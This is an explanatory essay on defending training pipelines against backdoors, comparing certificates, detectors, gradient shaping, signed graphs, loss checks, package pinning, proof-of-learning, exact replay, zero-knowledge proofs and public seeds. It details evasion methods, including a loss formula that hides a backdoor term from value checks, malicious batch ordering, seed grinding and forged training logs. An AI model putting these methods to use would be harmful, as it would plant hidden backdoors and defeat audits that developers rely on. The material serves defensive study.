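A certificate of robustness guarantees that no change below a certain size can alter the model's answer, which rules out backdoors with very small triggers. It doesn't rule out triggers such as a real object or a name in a review. Some small changes should alter the answer, such as adding a short line to the top of a handwritten 1, which can turn it into a 7. A tampered random number generator can also make some certificates false.

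Neural Cleanse would probably miss the flag trigger from the batch-selection experiments, because the flag affects 30% of the image and the detector looks for small patches. Goldwasser and colleagues hid a backdoor in a model's random layer and proved that no efficient test of the weights can detect it, as long as their cryptographic assumption holds.

### Why limiting rare examples doesn't help

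Gradient shaping limits the length of each example's gradient and adds random noise to the update. An attacker who has poisoned 1% of the examples can then contribute at most about 1% of the largest possible update, and the noise can hide much of that contribution. Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov chose settings strong enough to suppress ordinary poisoning of 1% of the dataset.

The same settings failed against the altered loss because the backdoor term was present in every batch. Shortening a gradient that combines the main task and the backdoor doesn't change their relative weight. The noise is random, so it partly cancels out over many steps, while the backdoor term keeps pushing the model in the same direction.

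Gradient shaping hurt the developer more than the attacker. It reduced main-task accuracy from 69.1% to about 66%, with or without the backdoor. It would more easily suppress the variant of the attack that alters only 10% of batches. But that variant is designed to save time, and an attacker has less need for it when gradient shaping already makes training much slower.

### Comparing each step with a signed reference

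To compute a gradient, the framework builds a computational graph, which records the operations that lead from the model's weights to the loss. The full attack adds a second forward pass to this graph.

Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov propose using this difference to detect the attack. An expert builds the graph with clean code, checks it and signs it. The training program then compares the graph behind every loss with the signed one, because an attack that acts on only some steps can still succeed. Counting calls to the standard loss function isn't enough, because malicious code can calculate a loss with ordinary arithmetic instead.

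The defence assumes that the attacker can change only the loss code and can't tamper with the reference graph. The first assumption is hard to guarantee, since any Python package in the same process could replace the function that compares the graphs. In the prototype, the graphs of a normal and a backdoored ResNet18 differ visibly, but the paper gives no rate of false alarms. Some models without backdoors use different layers for different inputs, so their graphs change from step to step.

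Ordinary data poisoning in memory seems to update the model efficiently while preserving its accuracy and leaving the computational graph unchanged, though Bagdasaryan and Shmatikov say they know of no efficient way to do this. PyTorch's graph records operations that involve the weights, and drawing a sticker on a photograph doesn't involve them. Loss code that receives the batch before the model does could overwrite a few photographs and labels, then run the normal forward pass and produce exactly the expected graph.

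The attacker would have to give up automatic balancing, which worked better than this kind of poisoning in the number-reader test. But Rance and colleagues reached success rates close to 100% by changing images and labels in augmentation code, so balancing isn't always necessary.

Batch selection also leaves the graph unchanged. The program performs the same operations on the chosen photographs as it would on any others.

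### Recomputing the loss

A developer could use separate code to recalculate each loss from the model's outputs and the true labels. This would catch the basic attack, which returns a weighted sum of two losses.

An attacker can get around a check of the value alone. Frameworks let code mark a number as a constant, so that the optimizer ignores how it depends on the weights. The attack code could return

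$$\ell_m + \ell_{m^*} - \operatorname{const}(\ell_{m^*}),$$

where $\ell_m$ is the main loss and $\ell_{m^*}$ is the backdoor loss. If these are 0.40 and 3.10, the code returns 0.40 + 3.10 − 3.10, or 0.40, which is exactly the honest value. But the gradient of the constant is zero, so the optimizer still receives the gradients of both tasks.

The check therefore has to cover the gradient too. This takes another forward and backward pass for each step checked, but the developer can check a random sample of steps. If the code attacks 10% of the batches, the probability that 100 random checks all miss it is $0.9^{100}$, or about one in 38,000. The checks need to run on another machine with a clean copy of the software, and the attack code must not be able to predict which steps they will cover.

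Even a perfect gradient check would pass a maliciously selected batch, because the gradient is correct for the examples in that batch.

### Pinned packages and signatures

Pinning a package means recording its exact version and cryptographic fingerprint so that the installer rejects any other file. It protects developers from a malicious release until they choose to upgrade.

A developer who pinned package versions and upgraded once a month would probably have avoided the malicious LiteLLM releases of March 2026, which were online for less than three hours. Pinning offers less protection against an altered loss function, which could stay in a library for months without anyone noticing. At the next upgrade, the developer would then pin the malicious version, and the pin would block any replacement for it.

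A digital signature shows that the holder of a particular key approved a file. Build provenance adds a signed record of the source code and build service that produced the file. In the Ultralytics compromise, the attacker uploaded two malicious releases directly, and these would have had no valid record from the project's build service. Two others came out of the tampered build and could have had genuine records.

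The Open Source Security Foundation, an industry group, released version 1.0 of a specification for signing models in 2025. The publisher signs a list of fingerprints of the model's files, so users can detect whether anyone has replaced the weights since. But a developer whose loss code was compromised would sign the backdoored model without knowing it. The signature identifies the publisher but doesn't show that the code or the model is harmless.

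### Keeping a log that someone else can replay

Another approach is to check the training run. *Protecting the integrity of the training procedure of neural networks* (2020) proposes that the developer commit to the training data in advance with a hash tree, which combines many data fingerprints into one. A verifier later chooses which parts of the training to repeat, and the developer reveals only the data those parts need.

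In *Proof-of-Learning*, Jia, Yaghini and colleagues (2021) developed a similar idea to settle disputes over who trained a model. The trainer saves the weights as checkpoints at regular intervals and records which examples it used between them, with a signature for each example. The log also includes the training settings, optimizer and loss function. A verifier restarts training from selected checkpoints and checks whether the resulting weights are close to those in the next checkpoint.

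The verifier has to accept small differences because two runs on different hardware rarely produce identical weights. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2021), in *"Adversarial Examples" for Proof-of-Learning*, showed how to forge a log that passes verification. The forger starts from the finished model, invents earlier checkpoints, and adjusts training examples until training on them appears to lead from one checkpoint to the next. This took much less computation than real training. A contractor who had planted a backdoor could use the same method to forge a log that shows no sign of it.

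According to *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024), a full fix for these weaknesses depends on a better understanding of how optimization works. *Proof-of-Learning with Incentive Security* (2024) concludes that no known method verifies training with less computation than repeating it. It proposes random checks with penalties large enough to make cheating unprofitable. These penalties may deter a contractor with a business to lose, but an anonymous contributor to a code library has much less to fear from them.

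### Using memory to check the training data

*Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud, 2023) describes a test that needs less computation. A language model does slightly better on text it has just trained on than on similar new text, and this advantage fades as training continues. If the trainer's log is accurate, the model's advantage on each section of the data should be greatest at the checkpoint immediately after it trained on that section.

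The experiments used GPT-2, with 124 million parameters, and published Pythia models with up to 1 billion. The verifier needs to sample only about 1% of the data. Including the check of the trainer's seed, the added tests use about 1.3% as much compute as the original training. The tests caught logs that joined two separate runs and logs with invented checkpoints in between.

The method is much weaker against a small number of undisclosed examples, because a verifier who doesn't know about the data can't test the model's memory of it. When Choi and colleagues added undisclosed data to one section of training, the memory test didn't detect it. The weights had moved unusually far in that section, so the verifier knew where to retrain, and retraining exposed the addition. The smallest addition tested was 5% of the section's data. Choi and colleagues say their protocol can't yet detect inserted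 backdoors.

An attack through batch selection could take up even less of the training run. Each section of the GPT-2 run had 1,000 updates, so five attack batches would make up 0.5% of one section. If the verifier retrained two of the 18 sections at random, it would have an 11% chance of including the attacked one. The memory test also checks only which section an example belongs to, so it can't detect a changed order within a section.

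*Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* adds that Choi and colleagues tested attacks only one at a time. Their method also requires the trainer to show the verifier its data, code and weights. *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?* (2023) suggests doing the retraining on a cluster that can't communicate with the outside world and keeps no data afterwards.

### Exact replay on different hardware

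In *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024) remove the small rounding differences that make forged logs possible. Computers round the result of each addition, so adding the same numbers in a different order can change the last digits. Different graphics processors split up the work differently, and the resulting discrepancies grow over thousands of updates.

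The method calculates each intermediate result with extra digits and then rounds it. This removes most discrepancies between machines, but occasionally one machine's result falls just below a rounding boundary and another's just above it. The trainer therefore records which way it rounded, and the auditor rounds the same way. The trainer doesn't record the direction for results that are already very close to a rounded value, because copying it could push the auditor's result to the wrong value.

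With these records, three types of Nvidia processor produced identical weights in tests on ResNet-50, an image model with 23 million parameters, and GPT-2, with 117 million. If the trainer's and auditor's results differ, they compare fingerprints of their checkpoints, halving the range each time until they find the first checkpoint that differs. With 1,024 checkpoints, this takes about ten comparisons. A judge can then repeat only the training between that checkpoint and the one before it.

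Having an auditor repeat the training would catch a contractor who secretly added a backdoor term to the agreed loss. The auditor needs enough computing power, and the trainer must be willing to hand over its settings and random numbers. An alternative is to train on secure processors, which can certify what program they ran. Srivastava and colleagues note that this slows training, and that extracting the secret key from even one processor removes the guarantee.

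### Proofs without revealing the data

A zero-knowledge proof can convince a verifier that a training run followed a stated algorithm without revealing the data or the weights. The survey *Crypto x AI, AI x Crypto* (2026) explains that proving training is much harder than proving a single answer from a model, because training is long and often involves randomness, and each step depends on the last. Most early systems handled only simple models such as logistic regression and decision trees, according to *A Framework for Cryptographic Verifiability of End-to-End AI Pipelines* (2025). Some later systems save time by proving only a random sample of the training steps.

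Kaizen, one of the more practical systems, can produce proofs of training for VGG-11, a small image network. Srivastava and colleagues report that it takes 22 minutes to prove one batch of 16 examples, while *zkLLMPoT* (Liang, Guo and colleagues, 2026) reports about 15 minutes per training step. If both figures are for batches of 16, proving one pass through CIFAR-10's 50,000 training images would take 33 to 48 days.

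Liang and colleagues report much faster proofs for much larger language models. Proving the main operations took 41 to 59 seconds for models with 1.1 to 1.5 billion parameters, and 131 seconds for one with 13 billion. These proofs show that a finished model achieves a stated score on text that the auditor chooses after the trainer has fixed the weights, but they don't cover training.

That order stops the trainer from adjusting the model to suit the test, but it doesn't help the auditor guess a trigger. If the trigger were a name that appears in one text in a million, a test on 10,000 randomly chosen texts would have about a 1% chance of including it.

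### A faithful run of a malicious program

Suppose a developer unknowingly trains with a library that contains an altered loss function. An accurate log records that version of the library. An auditor who installs the same version and repeats the run gets exactly the same weights, and a zero-knowledge proof of the run is valid. All the checks pass because the developer ran the stated program, and that program plants the backdoor.

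Replay is much more useful if the auditor obtains the software independently. With a clean copy of the loss code, the auditor's weights would diverge from the developer's at the first attacked step. The two copies would otherwise have to match, because even an honest change to the library can alter the weights. If the weights did differ, the auditor would still have to find out why.

A reliable log also helps after someone discovers a compromise. If each model's log includes the fingerprints of all the software used to train it, a company can find the models trained with the malicious version and retrain them.

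### Choosing the shuffle in public

An auditor who replays the batches listed in the log will reproduce the effect of a malicious batch order, so the auditor also has to establish that the order was random. Shumailov and colleagues call on developers to show where the randomness behind their batches came from.

In a scheme described by Choi and colleagues, the trainer computes a fingerprint of every example, combines the fingerprints with a 32-bit number it chooses, and uses the result as the seed for the starting weights and the shuffle. Anyone with the fingerprints and the number can then recompute the order. The trainer can still run honest experiments with different seeds by changing the number.

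A dishonest trainer who can choose a 32-bit seed has about 4.3 billion batch orders to choose from. An attacker can try a million seeds and keep the order that works best, and the logged seed will still reproduce that order. If only one in a million fair shuffles would be favourable enough, the attacker has a 63% chance of finding at least one in those million tries.

The batch-replacement attack gives a rough idea of how useful choosing the seed might be. The attacker picked each attack batch from 300 random candidates, so getting one equally good batch at a fixed place in the shuffle would take about 300 seeds. Two such batches would take about 90,000 seeds, three about 27 million and four about 8 billion. Most models needed three to five attack batches. A million seeds would be enough for two, and a 32-bit seed, which has about 4 billion possible values, would be enough for three.

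This attack would still be difficult. The gradients depend on the current weights, so the attacker would have to train a model up to the chosen point for every seed, or use a method that needs less computation, such as counting images of the target class. Unlike in the batch-replacement attack, the attacker also couldn't repeat or omit examples.

Removing the trainer's 32-bit number wouldn't solve the problem, because changing one pixel in one image also produces a new seed. The developer should instead publish a fingerprint of the data, code and settings, and name a future value from a public source of random numbers, such as NIST's prototype service, which publishes a new value every minute. The training program then combines the fingerprint with that value to get its seed, so nobody knows the batch order until it is too late to change the data.

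An attacker could still prepare many slightly different datasets, publish a fingerprint of each, and report only the run with the best order. Developers would therefore need to list every fingerprint they publish and explain any run they abandon. Honest developers restart failed runs, so the rules would have to allow some retries. With ten retries, an attacker could choose from only eleven orders.

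A public seed could also protect the random layer that Goldwasser and colleagues used to hide their backdoor. Their attack draws numbers from a special distribution, and an honest generator would almost never produce similar numbers by chance, so trying more seeds wouldn't help an attacker. The defence would still require clean code for turning the seed into weights.

### Checking which examples reached the model

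A public seed determines which examples the training program should request, but a compromised disk could return different ones. The developer therefore needs to record a fingerprint of each example as it enters the program and check the fingerprints against the expected order. If the program randomly crops or flips images, it should fingerprint them before changing them, or derive the crops and flips from the public seed too.

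When the program is supposed to use every example once per epoch, counting how often each example is used reveals batch replacement. Counting is less useful when the program draws examples independently, as some samplers do, because even an epoch without tampering then leaves out about 37% of the dataset by chance. A few missing or repeated examples therefore don't prove that batches were replaced.

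Looking for unusual batches wouldn't work well either. In a CIFAR-10 epoch without tampering, around five of the 32-image batches would contain at least as many images of the target class as the most extreme of the attacker's 300 candidate batches. Three to five attack batches could easily pass as chance, so the developer has to compare the whole order with the one the seed should have produced.

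The table compares the defences on three kinds of attack. "Should catch" marks a prediction based on how the defence works, and "untested" marks a combination that none of the experiments above included.

| Defence | Altered loss | Batch replacement | Tampered random layer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neural Cleanse and SentiNet | Miss it if the attack includes an evasion term (tested) | Untested | Miss it, if the cryptographic assumption holds |
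| Gradient shaping | Misses it (tested) | Untested | Misses it |
| Trusted computational graph | Should catch an extra forward pass; misses images overwritten in memory | Misses it | Misses it |
| Recomputed loss and gradient | Should catch it on the steps checked | Misses it | Misses it |
| Pinned packages | Block later malicious releases; miss code in the pinned version | Same, if the sampler is in a package | Same, if the generator is in a package |
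| Signatures and build provenance | Miss it if the attacker controls the source or the build | Same | Same |
| Exact replay with the same software | Misses it | Misses it if the auditor copies the logged batches | Misses it |
| Exact replay with clean software | Should catch it | Should catch it if the auditor regenerates the order | Should catch it if the auditor regenerates the draws |
| Zero-knowledge proof of training | Misses it if the stated program is malicious | Misses it if the proof doesn't cover the order | Misses it if the proof doesn't cover the draws |
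| Public seed with fingerprints of each batch | Misses it | Should catch it | Should catch it if clean code turns the seed into weights |
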